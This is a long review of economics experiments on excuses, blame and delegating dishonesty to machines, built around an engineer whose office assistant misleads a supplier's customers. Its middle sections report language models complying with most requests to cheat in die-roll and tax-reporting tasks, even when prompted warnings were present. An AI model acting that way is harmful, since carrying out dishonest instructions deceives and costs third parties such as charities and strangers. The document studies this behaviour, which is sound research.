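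Unlike Dana and colleagues, Batson's group asked people how they felt. Students who flipped the coin and took the better task rated themselves as more moral and less guilty than students who took it without flipping. Some of the flippers had won honestly and had nothing to feel guilty about, but Batson, Thompson and Chen (2002) found no support for the idea that they explained the higher morality ratings. However, the students chose whether to flip, so those who did may have been people who felt less guilty anyway.

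In these studies, the coin mostly did not determine the outcome. People seem to have felt better for having used a fair procedure, even when they did not accept its result. An engineer would be doing something similar if she reran a failed safety test until it passed and then told herself that the assistant had been tested.

A more charitable explanation of why people turn to chance is that they think a lottery is fair. Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2018), in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, found that people deciding in advance most often chose the option that gave fair chances. This could explain why Batson's students picked up the coin, though not why they disregarded it. The explanation fits the timer experiment poorly, because the computer's two options were an even split and one that favoured the dictator. People's views of what counts as a fair lottery are also biased. Spiekermann describes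 an experiment by Bicchieri and Chavez in which one player could split $10 equally, keep $8, or toss a coin between the two. Of the proposers, 81% considered the coin toss fair, compared with 51% of the recipients.

### Risk as a reason to keep the money

Exley (2016), in *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, addressed the problem that chance makes harm less certain. The experiment measured how people respond to a risk when they have nothing to gain from exaggerating it, and then how the same people respond to the same risk when exaggerating it benefits them.

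Exley first found the donation to the American Red Cross that each student valued as much as $10 for themselves. The average was $17.30. Some later choices involved a donation that might pay the charity nothing. A 5% risk of this reduced the donation's value to students by 8% when they compared it with a smaller but certain donation, and by 32%, from $10 to about $6.80, when they compared it with money for themselves.

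Any distrust of the charity or the experimenter would not explain how students treated risks to their own money. A 50% chance of getting nothing reduced the value they placed on a lottery for themselves by about half when the alternative was certain money for themselves, but by only 40% when it was a certain donation. In both cases, they treated the risk in whichever way let them keep more. Students who did this were also more likely to avoid information in a version of Dana and colleagues' hidden-information task.

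The main results come from only 57 of 100 students, because 42 of the others would not give up $10 even for a $30 donation. The effect was larger when Exley included those 42. It also appeared in a smaller study in which the money went to another student instead of the charity.

Safety work usually has uncertain benefits. Another month of testing costs the engineer's firm a month of sales and may not uncover anything. If engineers behave as Exley's students did, they might judge the odds realistically when choosing between two safety measures, but dwell on the chance that a measure will achieve nothing when choosing between that measure and shipping on time.

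Unknown odds leave even more room for interpretation. Haisley and Weber (2010), in *Self-Serving Interpretations of Ambiguity in Other-Regarding Behavior*, gave dictators a choice between a fairly equal split and a selfish one that left the recipient with a lottery ticket. Although people normally prefer known odds, dictators chose the selfish option more often when the odds of the recipient's lottery were unknown than when they were known to be 50%. In an earlier working paper, Haisley and Weber (2005) found that dictators kept this favourable view of the unknown lottery even when they were paid to be accurate. The bias disappeared when the experimenters held dictators to the view of ambiguity they had expressed before it could excuse a selfish choice. A firm could try the same remedy by writing down how it will treat unmeasured risks before it has a release date to meet.

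Unknown odds may not be a better excuse than known ones. In a later experiment on charitable giving, Villeval and colleagues found that people used both as excuses to a similar extent.

### Blame for bad luck

Chance also affects how other people judge someone afterwards. Philosophers call it moral luck when our judgement of a person depends on something the person did not control. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and Punishment*, gives the example of two drunk drivers who skid off an icy road in Massachusetts. One hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine. The other hits and kills a girl and faces at least two and a half years in prison.

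Cushman wrote short stories that independently varied whether a person believed an action would cause harm, whether the person wanted the harm, and whether it occurred. In one, Jenny welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding, and the partner either burns a hand or happens to let go in time. Some readers rated how wrong the behaviour was, and others rated how much blame the person deserved. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings each factor explained.

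| Factor | Wrongness | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that harm would follow | 62% | 50% |
| Desire for the harm | 21% | 13% |
| Whether harm occurred | 3% | 22% |

Kupfer and colleagues (2026), in *Mental States*, still rely on these experiments as evidence that judgements of wrongness depend mainly on what a person believed and wanted. By that standard, whether an email reaches the upholsterer's customers makes little difference to how wrong the engineer's default is, but it makes much more difference to how much people blame her.

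*Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game* (Cushman, Dreber and colleagues, 2009) describes a dice game that comes closer to the engineer's situation. One player divided $10 by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. The first die usually gave the roller everything, the second usually split the money equally, and the third usually gave everything to the other player, but any die could produce any of the three results. The other player could then raise or lower the roller's earnings by up to $9, at no personal cost.

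Rollers who chose the selfish die lost $1.47 more on average than those who chose the fair one, but a selfish result cost them $4.29 more than a fair result, whichever die they had chosen. Part of that $4.29 difference was an attempt to even out the earnings, since a selfish result still cost rollers $2.17 more than a fair one when they had no choice of die. The remaining $2.12 or so appeared only when rollers had some control over the odds. Each version had 30 pairs of players, so these amounts are rough.

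Cushman and colleagues suggest that people punish such accidents because punishment can teach a lesson, which makes sense only if the person can prevent the next one. Nobes and colleagues (2023) suggest instead that a bad outcome makes people think the person was negligent, and that they blame the person for the negligence. Outcomes affect blame less when people compare a lucky and an unlucky person side by side. Most then consider the two equally blameworthy, though punishment still depends on the outcome more than blame does.

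### A die and an AI model

An engineer who releases an assistant cannot predict its next email, just as a gambler cannot predict the next roll, but she can test the assistant beforehand. If it sends a false message in 1% of tasks, the chance that 300 test tasks produce none is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so 300 clean tests are fairly good evidence that the true rate is below 1%, provided that customers' tasks resemble the test tasks. She can also change the odds with different training, narrower permissions or an approval step. A false message that is very unlikely in one task may be nearly certain across many. At one false message per 1,000 tasks, an assistant that handles 10,000 tasks a day will send about ten of them daily.

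These differences weaken the excuse people had in Dana and colleagues' timer experiment, because that excuse depended on nobody being able to tell who had chosen. Software can keep logs, which often let an investigator tell a default the engineer set from a sentence the model wrote. The upholsterer will probably never see the logs, so the excuse may still convince the people harmed.

The hidden-information experiment applies more strongly to a model than to a fair die, whose odds are already known. A developer can nearly always learn more about a model, so her ignorance is partly her choice. Testing costs more than a free click, and she may skip it for reasons unrelated to her conscience. Haisley and Weber's result gives her another reason to skip it, because the odds stay conveniently vague only until somebody measures them. Exley's result applies almost unchanged, because no amount of testing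 makes the benefit of the next safeguard certain.

Outsiders may not treat a model as they would a die. A model that words its own emails looks more like the intermediaries in Oexl and Grossman's *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary* (2013), who were blamed for their choices, than like a random draw. People can also give a model a vague instruction and leave it to fill in the rest, which they cannot do with a die.

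If outsiders see the model as something like a die, Cushman and colleagues' game suggests that they will still hold the engineer to account for harm it causes by chance. She has more control than the rollers in the game, who could only pick from three dice with fixed odds. Nobody asked the rollers how responsible they felt, so the game cannot show whether that extra control would make her feel more responsible. She can also learn from failures. Once the assistant has told one stranger something false, she knows that it can happen and which default let the email through, whereas a bad roll of a fair die doesn't help a gambler predict the next one.

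## Experiments in which people tell a machine to act for them

People who delegate a decision to software can spell out every step or just state a goal. A vague goal may let them get a dishonest result without asking for one. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in 13 experiments, mostly on Americans recruited online.

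### Rules, training data and a dial

Most of the experiments use the die-roll task, a standard test of honesty. Participants watch ten rolls of a die on a screen and report each result, earning from one cent for a reported 1 to six cents for a reported 6. Everyone in the first two experiments saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Although the stakes are tiny and the money comes out of the researchers' budget, people who cheat in this task are also more likely to dodge fares on public transport and to deceive customers.

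In the first experiment, some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave all ten reports to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

- With rules, the participant chose which number the program should report for each of the six possible rolls. To cheat, they had to enter something like "if the die shows 2, report 6".
- With training data, the participant picked one of three sample datasets for the program to learn from. The reports in one dataset were accurate, those in another were sometimes too high, and those in the last were always six. Each dataset listed ten rolls but only five reports, to mimic the way programmers rarely read all of their data.
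- With a goal, the participant set a seven-step dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

The second experiment had 801 people, and those offered a program could choose to report the rolls themselves instead. The table shows how many people were honest. Its last three rows count only those who delegated. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Who reported the rolls | Honest, roughly | Range when delegation was compulsory | Range when it was optional |
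|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| A program following rules | 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| A program given training data | 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| A program given a goal on the dial | 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the discomfort people feel when cheating makes them look dishonest to themselves or others. People who write rules have to spell out the lie, while those who pick a dataset or set a dial can leave the program to produce it and so keep some plausible deniability.

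Two of Köbis and colleagues' results fit this explanation badly. First, a quarter of the people who wrote rules for the machine cheated, compared with about 5% of those who reported for themselves, even though the rules left nothing vague. The researchers had not expected this. Perhaps deciding on all the lies in advance is easier than repeatedly seeing a 2 and typing 6. Second, they had predicted that more people would delegate when the interface was vaguer, but about half delegated whichever interface they were offered. If people valued the dial as an excuse, more of them should have chosen to use it. In later experiments, 74% of participants, including most of those who had cheated, said they would rather do such a task themselves in future. People seem to have used the excuse when it was available but not sought it out.

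### What the dial measures

Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have counted as honest 14% of the time, close to the observed rate. The results held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead of these categories, so random choice probably doesn't explain the whole effect. But someone who left the dial in the middle because they were unsure what it did still counted as a partial cheat.

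In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025) tested directly whether the vagueness of the same dial makes people cheat. They gave some of their 788 participants a table showing what the program would report at each setting. Separately, they changed the dial's labels to "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" for some participants.

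The table made no difference to cheating. On a scale from 1 (fully honest) to 7 (maximum cheating), people who saw it chose 4.28 on average, and people who did not see it chose 4.09. Those who saw the table paid attention to it. They tried seven or eight settings on average before committing to one, and they predicted their earnings more accurately than people without it. If people liked the dial because nobody could tell what the program would do, the table should have reduced cheating.

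Changing the labels raised the share of people who chose full honesty from 11% to 30% and lowered the share who chose the maximum from 31% to 20%. One explanation, close to Köbis and colleagues' account, is that people find it harder to think of themselves as honest when they have to select the word "cheating". "Profit" would then be an example of what Bandura calls euphemistic labelling.

The other explanation is that the original dial changed what people thought the rules were. An experimenter who offers a "maximize profit" setting in a paid task appears to allow people to use it. Participants rated a high setting as more permissible under the original labels, and said they had felt more honest. Someone who thinks the setting is allowed has no guilt to suppress. Köbis and colleagues also tried the labels "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit" and found the same high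 rate of cheating, but those labels don't mention lying either.

The labels can't fully explain why people were less honest when they used a machine. Even with "cheating" written on the dial, 70% of people chose something other than full honesty, whereas about 95% of Köbis and colleagues' participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. The samples differ, but the gap is very large. Some of it may come from the dial's middle settings, which let people feel they have struck a compromise. Some may also come from the task without a machine, in which the roll appeared on the participant's own screen and the researchers could check each report against it. Köbis and colleagues acknowledge that this version of the task makes people more honest. A false report is a lie that someone could catch, whereas a dial setting isn't a false statement, and that could make a dishonest setting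 easier to choose even for a person who feels fully responsible for the result.

### Instructions in plain language

People usually instruct today's AI systems in words, as they would a colleague. Köbis and colleagues therefore had 390 people report some die rolls themselves and write instructions for a human agent and a chatbot to report others. Scientific American quotes one participant who asked the agent to do what was right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

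Participants said they had wanted some cheating in a quarter of the instructions, about the same share as with rules. Independent readers put the figure at 40%, largely because they saw more requests for partial cheating. Both figures are far below the rate with the dial.

There was no evidence that people asked the chatbot to cheat more than they asked the human. If a machine relieved people of responsibility better than a human go-between does, we would expect them to ask more of the machine, so this result counts somewhat against that idea. It doesn't settle the question, because each participant wrote both instructions and some may have wanted to be consistent.

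Human and machine agents differed in their behavior much more than the instructions written for them did. Köbis and colleagues recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them for matching what the writer had wanted. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, gives the figures. Humans and OpenAI's GPT-4 both followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When told to cheat as much as possible, GPT-4 complied in 93% of cases and the humans in only 42%, although refusing could cost them money. The difference remained when humans and machines received the instructions written for each other. Of three other models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of requests to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

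Of the 390 instructions written for the chatbot, 55 (14%) asked for full cheating. If people ask human agents for full cheating equally often, roughly 6 in every 100 delegated tasks would end in full cheating as requested with a human agent (0.14 × 0.42) and 13 with GPT-4 (0.14 × 0.93). Full cheating would roughly double even if the people giving the instructions felt exactly as responsible as before. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, delegation hardly hurt recipients because most deputies chose the fair split. Recipients lose that protection if a program that carries out unfair instructions replaces a deputy who would have resisted them.

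Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a task in which cheating had a victim. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had to declare their income. A 35% tax on the declared amount went to the Red Cross. The 695 people whose instructions were usable told human agents to declare 85.0% of their income on average, and told machines to declare 82.9%. The difference was statistically significant but small, and independent readers couldn't detect it in the wording. Human agents complied with 26% of requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 complied with 61%.

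The researchers also added warnings to the models' instructions. The three warnings were a general reminder about fairness and integrity, a statement that misreporting was a form of dishonesty, and a prohibition on misreporting in the specific task. They placed each warning either in the system prompt (instructions that a developer writes and users do not see) or at the end of the user's message. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 mostly stopped complying whichever warning it received. The other three models still mostly complied, unless the prohibition came at the end of the user's message. The same warning worked best in the tax task.

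This is discouraging for a developer, who controls the system prompt but can't foresee every lie that users might request. AI companies have since replaced these models, which date from 2023 and 2024, so the compliance rates are a poor guide to current systems. People's requests are likely to change more slowly.

### Asking a machine for more than one would ask a person

The experiments with the dial had no human agent for comparison. Purcell, Köbis and colleagues (2026) included one in *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation*. In their die-reporting task, 600 people told either a human or an AI agent how strongly to put profit ahead of accuracy, and cheating could cost a charity money. People made more unethical requests of the AI. Köbis and colleagues had found something similar in a supplementary study in which participants chose an agent after seeing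 its past reports. Participants preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, but were more likely to pick a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine. This resembles Hamman and colleagues' money game, in which dictators also chose their agents.

People may be more willing to make an improper request of a machine because they are embarrassed to ask another person, or expect a person to refuse. Either explanation could hold even if they feel just as responsible when the agent is a machine.

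Purcell and colleagues also let 300 observers pay to flag a request, which cancelled the requester's gain in favour of the charity. Observers flagged more often when the request was more unethical, but they treated requests to humans and to AI alike. Their flagging fully offset the extra harm from delegating to AI. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports that people considered an unfair offer even less appropriate when a machine made it on someone's behalf than when a human did. Using an AI agent may therefore not protect someone from other people's disapproval, although Feier and colleagues did find more lenient punishment in their puzzle task.

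### Did anyone feel less guilty?

Köbis and colleagues asked participants how guilty and how responsible they felt, on seven-point scales at the end of each main study, but found no clear interpretation of the answers. They therefore infer the lower moral cost from the cheating. Like the early laboratory work on moral disengagement, their studies lack direct evidence of the change in feeling thought to link the situation to the behaviour.

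Engelmann and colleagues also found that neither the table nor the labels affected guilt. Their participants reported little guilt about the false reports or the size of their bonus. These averages could conceal an effect. If the word "cheating" made those who still cheated feel worse but also left fewer people with anything to feel guilty about, the two changes might cancel out.

In the most direct comparison, *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine* (Kirchkamp and Strobel, 2018), people made a dictator-game decision jointly with either another human or a machine. The type of partner had no effect on how responsible or guilty they felt, and only a small, statistically insignificant effect on their choices. Both kinds of partner could still reduce how responsible people feel to the same extent.

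In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) studied a choice that did not affect participants' own pay. Participants chose whether the researchers would donate a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven, and the researchers made the donation for one participant in ten. Depending on their group, participants could instead leave the decision to another participant or to an AI, but would then never learn what was chosen. Across two experiments with 5,639 people, participants were significantly more likely to delegate to an AI than to another participant.

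People also rated AI's ability to make moral decisions more highly when they could delegate to it, particularly if the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people adjust their beliefs about AI to justify handing over the responsibility. An engineer who wants to drop an approval step has a similar reason to overrate her model. She would feel that she had acted responsibly, rather than suppress her guilt, so a questionnaire about guilt would not reveal the problem.

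Giroux, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, asked shoppers to imagine an error at the checkout and say whether they would report it and how guilty they would feel. People were less willing to report it at a self-checkout machine or an AI checkout than to a human cashier, and least willing when the machine seemed least human. Lower expected guilt statistically accounted for the difference, and the researchers ruled out empathy and the chance of getting caught as explanations. However, the study measured only what people said they would do, and those who had already decided to stay silent may have reported less guilt for that reason.

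The review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) cites further experiments in which people felt less guilty about exploiting a machine than a human. In those experiments, as at the checkout, the machine is the target. When an office assistant misleads a supplier's customers, the people harmed are human, so we can't infer from how people feel about exploiting a machine how they will feel about harming someone through one.

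### Lying to a machine

*Honesty in the Digital Age* (Maréchal, Cohn and Gesche, 2018) also studied people dealing with a machine, but the machine did not act for them. Students in Zurich tossed a coin ten times at home, where nobody could check the results, and earned 2 Swiss francs for each toss they reported as successful. Some reported to an experimenter by voice call or text chat, and others to an online form or an automated voice system.

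Honest people would report success half the time on average. If a fraction c of unsuccessful tosses are falsely reported as successes, the reported success rate is 0.5 + 0.5c, so researchers can estimate cheating in a group without catching anyone. People who called the experimenter reported about 54% successes, which implies that they lied on about 7.6% of their unsuccessful tosses. People who used the form reported about 62%, which implies 23.4%. The implied rate of lying was about 12% with text chat and 20% with the automated voice, even though the voice was a recording of the experimenters. People seem to have been more honest because there was a person at the other end, whether or not they could hear a voice.

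Maréchal and colleagues attribute this to concern about what others think. People reporting to a machine were almost three times as likely as those reporting to a human to claim eight or more successes, which looks suspicious. Scores of six or seven, which are more believable, were about equally common in both groups. In a second experiment, participants could choose between a call and the form. Those who had reported more successes in an earlier round, and so had probably cheated more, preferred the form.

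People who report to a machine still tell the lie themselves, so they have no delegate to blame. The machine affects them only by replacing a human listener. People who act through a machine may also lack a human listener, so experimenters have to separate that effect from the effect of delegating. In Köbis and colleagues' first two experiments, participants who reported their own rolls also entered them on a computer, and about 95% of them were honest. The lack of a human listener therefore can't explain why people cheated more with the dial. It could explain why Purcell and colleagues' participants asked more of an AI than of a human.

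An engineer who sets an assistant's defaults alone has no human listener either. If people are laxer because no one is listening, she might choose more cautiously when she has to explain the setting to a colleague, even if she feels no more responsible for what the assistant does.

### From users to developers

Developers work much like the participants who used the training data and the dial. They choose a model's training examples and set its goals, but they don't specify each act. Some have commercial reasons not to ask how the software reaches the goal. Köbis and colleagues mention a rental pricing program marketed as "driving every possible opportunity to increase price". The US Justice Department sued its maker, alleging unlawful price-fixing. Köbis and colleagues also mention ride-hailing software that maximised profit by urging drivers to relocate, which created artificial shortages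 and pushed up fares. The people behind such products may never have asked for either tactic. Engelmann and colleagues' results suggest that labelling the tactic as what it is on the settings page would help more than explaining the mechanics to them.

Participants who set the dial to profit wanted the inflated reports and kept the money, but the engineer with the office assistant wants the late deliveries sorted out and gains nothing when the assistant tells a stranger that a supplier has closed. She gives the model a broad goal because that is how people build such products. The 85% who cheated with the dial are therefore not an estimate of how many developers are careless. To study developers like her, experimenters would have to give people a program that sometimes lied against their wishes and record how much trouble they took to check it.

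## Experiments in which people program or train a machine in advance

The engineer in the case sets her assistant's defaults once, and the program then applies them for months to people she has never heard of. The closest laboratory counterpart is an experiment in which people program or train a machine that later deals with others. Köbis and colleagues' participants did this by writing rules or picking a dataset, but most of them were deciding how much to take from a research budget. In the experiments below, people decide how to treat other participants.

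The results seem to conflict. People who programmed a machine were often more considerate than people who acted in the moment, but people who trained a machine with others were more selfish than people who trained one alone.

### Programming a car before the journey

In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019), Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch asked participants whether to turn on the air conditioning in a simulated car that had stopped. Turning it on was more comfortable, but leaving it off was better for the environment. Each participant played ten rounds with three others, all choosing at the same time without communicating. This is a social dilemma, in which each person gains by being selfish but the group does worse if everyone is.

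The researchers recruited 96 Americans online for the first experiment. Half made their choices in the moment, as drivers, and half programmed a self-driving car in advance. According to Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, the programmers were significantly more likely to leave the air conditioning off, regardless of how selfish they considered themselves. In the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019), Gratch says that earlier work on human intermediaries had led the researchers to expect that acting through a machine would make people more selfish.

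Carne, in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, summarises four more experiments, which brought the total to 1,225 participants. One supported the researchers' explanation that the selfish short-term reward is less salient to someone writing a program than to someone choosing on the spot. In another, programmers remained more cooperative even when they could reprogram the car during the game. Programmers also adjusted to how the others behaved, and the effect reappeared in an abstract version of the dilemma without cars.

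This explanation is about attention, so it could hold even if programmers felt no more responsible than drivers. But it suggests that people need not become careless when a machine and a delay separate them from the effects of their choices. De Melo and his co-authors also pointed out that their participants programmed their own cars, whereas in practice governments, manufacturers and owners may all influence how cars are programmed.

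### The machine or the early decision

An earlier set of experiments helps separate the effect of using a machine from the effect of deciding early. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2018), in *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented*, mostly used the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers to share some money with a responder, and neither gets anything if the responder rejects the offer. They also used the impunity game, in which the proposer keeps their share even if the responder rejects the offer.

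In the first experiment, 197 people acted as proposers dividing 20 lottery tickets. Those who programmed a computer agent to make the offer gave 7.22 tickets on average, compared with 6.39 for those who made it directly. Those who used the agent typed in the exact offer, so they had none of the plausible deniability that comes from giving an agent a vague goal.

In the second experiment, 198 people received offers of only two or three tickets. Those who had programmed an agent in advance, by stating which offers it should accept, accepted 39% of these low offers, compared with 62% for those who responded directly. The programmers also felt more distant from the other player (3.20 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.70). De Melo and colleagues interpret this as greater concern for fairness despite greater distance. Distance may also make it easier to reject a low offer in the ultimatum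 game, which takes money away from the proposer, but this can't be the whole explanation because programmers were also less willing to accept low offers in the impunity game, where rejecting them cost the proposer nothing. Still, people who insist on fair treatment for themselves are not necessarily more careful about harming others, so the proposers' offers are better evidence of care.

In a third experiment, some participants had no agent and stated in advance what they would do in each situation, as Bartling and Fischbacher's recipients had done. They were as concerned with fairness as people who programmed an agent, so deciding in advance seems to explain that concern. De Melo and colleagues suggest that people who have to cover every case look for a consistent rule, and that social norms supply one.

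Other researchers have found less benefit from deciding early. De Melo and colleagues cite a negotiation experiment by Grosz and others in which people were more demanding when they negotiated through a programmed agent than in person. They also cite Brandts and Charness, who found that stating choices in advance made no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, the type of game used in the car experiments. However, *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also reports more cooperation from people who programmed a vehicle in advance than from people who interacted directly.

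Machines can also make people more considerate without requiring them to decide in advance. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, 150 pairs of people drove robotic vehicles remotely, and automatic braking made them more willing to give way.

### Committing to a plan as a group

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) studied groups of six people trying to avoid a shared loss. Each person started with 40 units of money and could pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, there was a 90% chance that everyone lost everything.

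In some groups, people played for themselves. In others, each person chose one of five ready-made agents before the game and watched it play. The agents paid a fixed amount every round or adjusted to what the others paid, and they had neutral names such as "A" and "B". In a third version, people set an agent's behaviour themselves. The table includes a fourth version, in which each group had three people and three agents taken from successful groups in the third version.

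| Who played | Groups | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 67% |
| Six ready-made agents | 15 | 87% |
| Six customised agents | 8 | 88% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 69% |

Fernández Domingos and colleagues attribute the difference to commitment. A person who has handed the game to an agent can't give in to temptation halfway through, or stop paying out of anger when someone else stops. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment had very few groups. Of the 23 groups that used only agents, 20 succeeded, compared with 8 of the 12 groups of people. If agents made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the agent groups about one time in six.

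Greater success also doesn't show that people felt more responsible for one another. Someone who pays a fair share of 20 units keeps the other 20 if the group succeeds, while someone who pays nothing in a group that fails has a 10% chance of keeping all 40, or four on average. Paying is therefore in a person's own interest if the others pay too. When people customised their agents, the most common type (41%) paid mainly when others had paid too little, a strategy that Fernández Domingos and colleagues consider mostly selfish because it lets others go first. Payoffs also varied more among people who used agents, so some were making up for others who paid less. Most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time.

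### Teaching an AI to expect fairness

A developer may train a model by supplying examples of behaviour instead of writing rules. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, tested whether people behave differently when they know that their behaviour will train an AI. In five studies, participants decided whether to accept offers from people or an AI in the ultimatum game. Some knew that their answers would train an AI.

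People training an AI rejected unfair offers more often than the control group did, which meant giving up money. In the first study they had a selfish reason to do so, because the AI would later make offers to them. But *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news release from Washington University in St. Louis, describes the change as an adjustment towards fairness. It also reports that people rejected more unfair offers even when they would gain nothing from it, then or later. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, so this evidence is considerably stronger than that from the collective-risk game.

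These people seem to have accepted a small cost so that a machine would treat others better, which is the opposite of what we would expect if training a machine weakened their sense of responsibility. But according to the St. Louis Post-Dispatch (2024), participants who returned two or three days later played the same way, even after the researchers told them they were no longer training an AI. If they had rejected offers because they felt responsible for the AI's behaviour, they should have stopped. Perhaps they had formed a habit, or had come to see themselves as people who reject unfair offers.

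Treiman also cautioned that fairness is clearly defined in the ultimatum game but often isn't elsewhere, and that other people might train an AI with different aims. An engineer who wants the assistant to be useful may in good faith train it to act without asking first, because testers praised the versions that did.

### One trainer among a hundred

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) provides the main evidence that training a machine can weaken responsibility. It was a working paper from 2021, and the *European Economic Review* published it in 2025 as *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality*. Students in Frankfurt took part online. Both members of a pair first did the same tedious tasks to earn the money. One member, the dictator, then made 30 choices between two ways of dividing points. The "selfish"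 option gave the dictator at least as much as the other option.

A standard machine-learning algorithm learned from these choices and made a 31st choice by itself. That choice determined about half of the pair's earnings, and the dictators knew this from the start. Klockmann and colleagues varied whose choices the algorithm learned from.

- Some dictators were the only trainers of the algorithm that decided for their own pair.
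- Some supplied 1% of the training data, and 99 earlier dictators supplied the rest.
- Some shared the training equally with one earlier dictator, and the algorithm's choice affected both pairs.
- Some were the only trainers of an algorithm that decided for a different pair, while another dictator trained the one that decided for them.

The table shows how often dictators took the selfish option when it left the receiver worse off than the alternative would have. The last column shows how much weight a typical dictator gave to the receiver's earnings when the dictator was ahead.

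| Who trained the algorithm | Dictators | Selfish choices | Weight on the receiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictator alone, for their own pair | 34 | 66% | 0.39 |
| The dictator alone, for another pair | 30 | 69% | 0.38 |
| The dictator and one other | 34 | 80% | 0.25 |
| The dictator and 99 others | 29 | 80% | 0.25 |

The weights come from a model in which a dictator who is ahead values a division at

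(1 − β) × own points + β × receiver's points

where β is the weight on the receiver. Such a dictator will give up one point if the receiver gains more than (1 − β)/β points. With a β of 0.39 the receiver has to gain about 1.5 points, and with a β of 0.25 about 3. Dictators who shared the training therefore wanted their sacrifice to do roughly twice as much good before they would make it.

### Power over the outcome, or money from it

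Dictators who supplied 1% of the data had less responsibility for the algorithm's choice, but they also had less to gain from influencing it. A sole trainer who took the selfish option could profit immediately and again in the 31st round, while a dictator with 1% of the data could profit only immediately and might have taken more to compensate.

To test whether lost earnings made people selfish, Klockmann and colleagues included dictators who were the only ones training an algorithm for another pair. These dictators couldn't earn anything from the algorithm, so their incentives were nearly the same as those of dictators who supplied 1% of the training data, but they had full control over what it did to two other people. If lost earnings were the cause, the two groups should have been equally selfish. Instead, the dictators training for another pair took the selfish option 69% of the time,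 close to the 66% of those who trained for their own pair.

With about 30 dictators in each group, the similarity between 69% and 66% is weak evidence. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from about 10 percentage points less selfish to 15 points more, which includes the entire 14-point increase that Klockmann and colleagues wanted to explain. Comparing the sole trainers for another pair with the dictators who supplied 1% is more informative, because neither group had much money at stake in the algorithm's choice. These groups differ by about 12 points, with an interval from roughly 1 to 23. This supports the same conclusion, though the true effect could be quite small.

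Klockmann and colleagues inferred a change in how responsible dictators felt from the change in their choices, and did not ask them directly. They define responsibility as power over one's own or others' fate, which is close to pivotality. Like the groups in Falk, Neuber and Szech's experiment with mice, dictators who supplied 1% of the data might feel fully responsible but conclude that a fair choice would do less good.

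This explanation fits less well for the dictators who shared the training with one other person. They supplied half of the data for their own pair's 31st division and half for the other pair's, which paid out at half value. Their total influence was therefore about three quarters of a sole trainer's (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), yet they were as selfish as dictators who supplied only 1% of the data. If people were weighing up how much good they could do, we would expect these dictators to behave much more like the sole trainers. Sharing the training with anyone at all seems to have been enough of an excuse. However, Klockmann and colleagues analysed only 34 of the 61 dictators in this group, because the others took part in a different period from the rest of the sample, and 34 is too few for such a fine comparison.

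Klockmann and colleagues also asked dictators to predict what an algorithm trained by others would choose. Dictators who expected more selfish choices were more selfish themselves. When dictators supplied only 1% of the data, this relationship was weaker and not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people with almost no influence don't need the further excuse that everyone else is selfish. But it is uncertain whether the relationship is really weaker at 1%, and selfish people may expect selfishness because they assume others are like them.

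### Harm to people who come later

*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), a companion study by the same researchers, tested whether people take more care when they know that an algorithm will affect strangers in future. Dictators again trained an algorithm with 30 choices, and some knew that their choices would also train an algorithm for a pair in a later session. Knowing this did not change how they divided the points. Dictators did not become fairer even when they would receive a payment that depended on what the later pair earned.

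Dictators did become fairer when that payment had a 50% chance of depending on the later receiver's earnings instead of the later dictator's. They chose more equal divisions and more often gave up points to increase the total. Klockmann and colleagues calculate that the change was too large to be explained by dictators only maximising their average earnings. It could still reflect a dislike of risk, since a fair division protects someone who might end up in either position.

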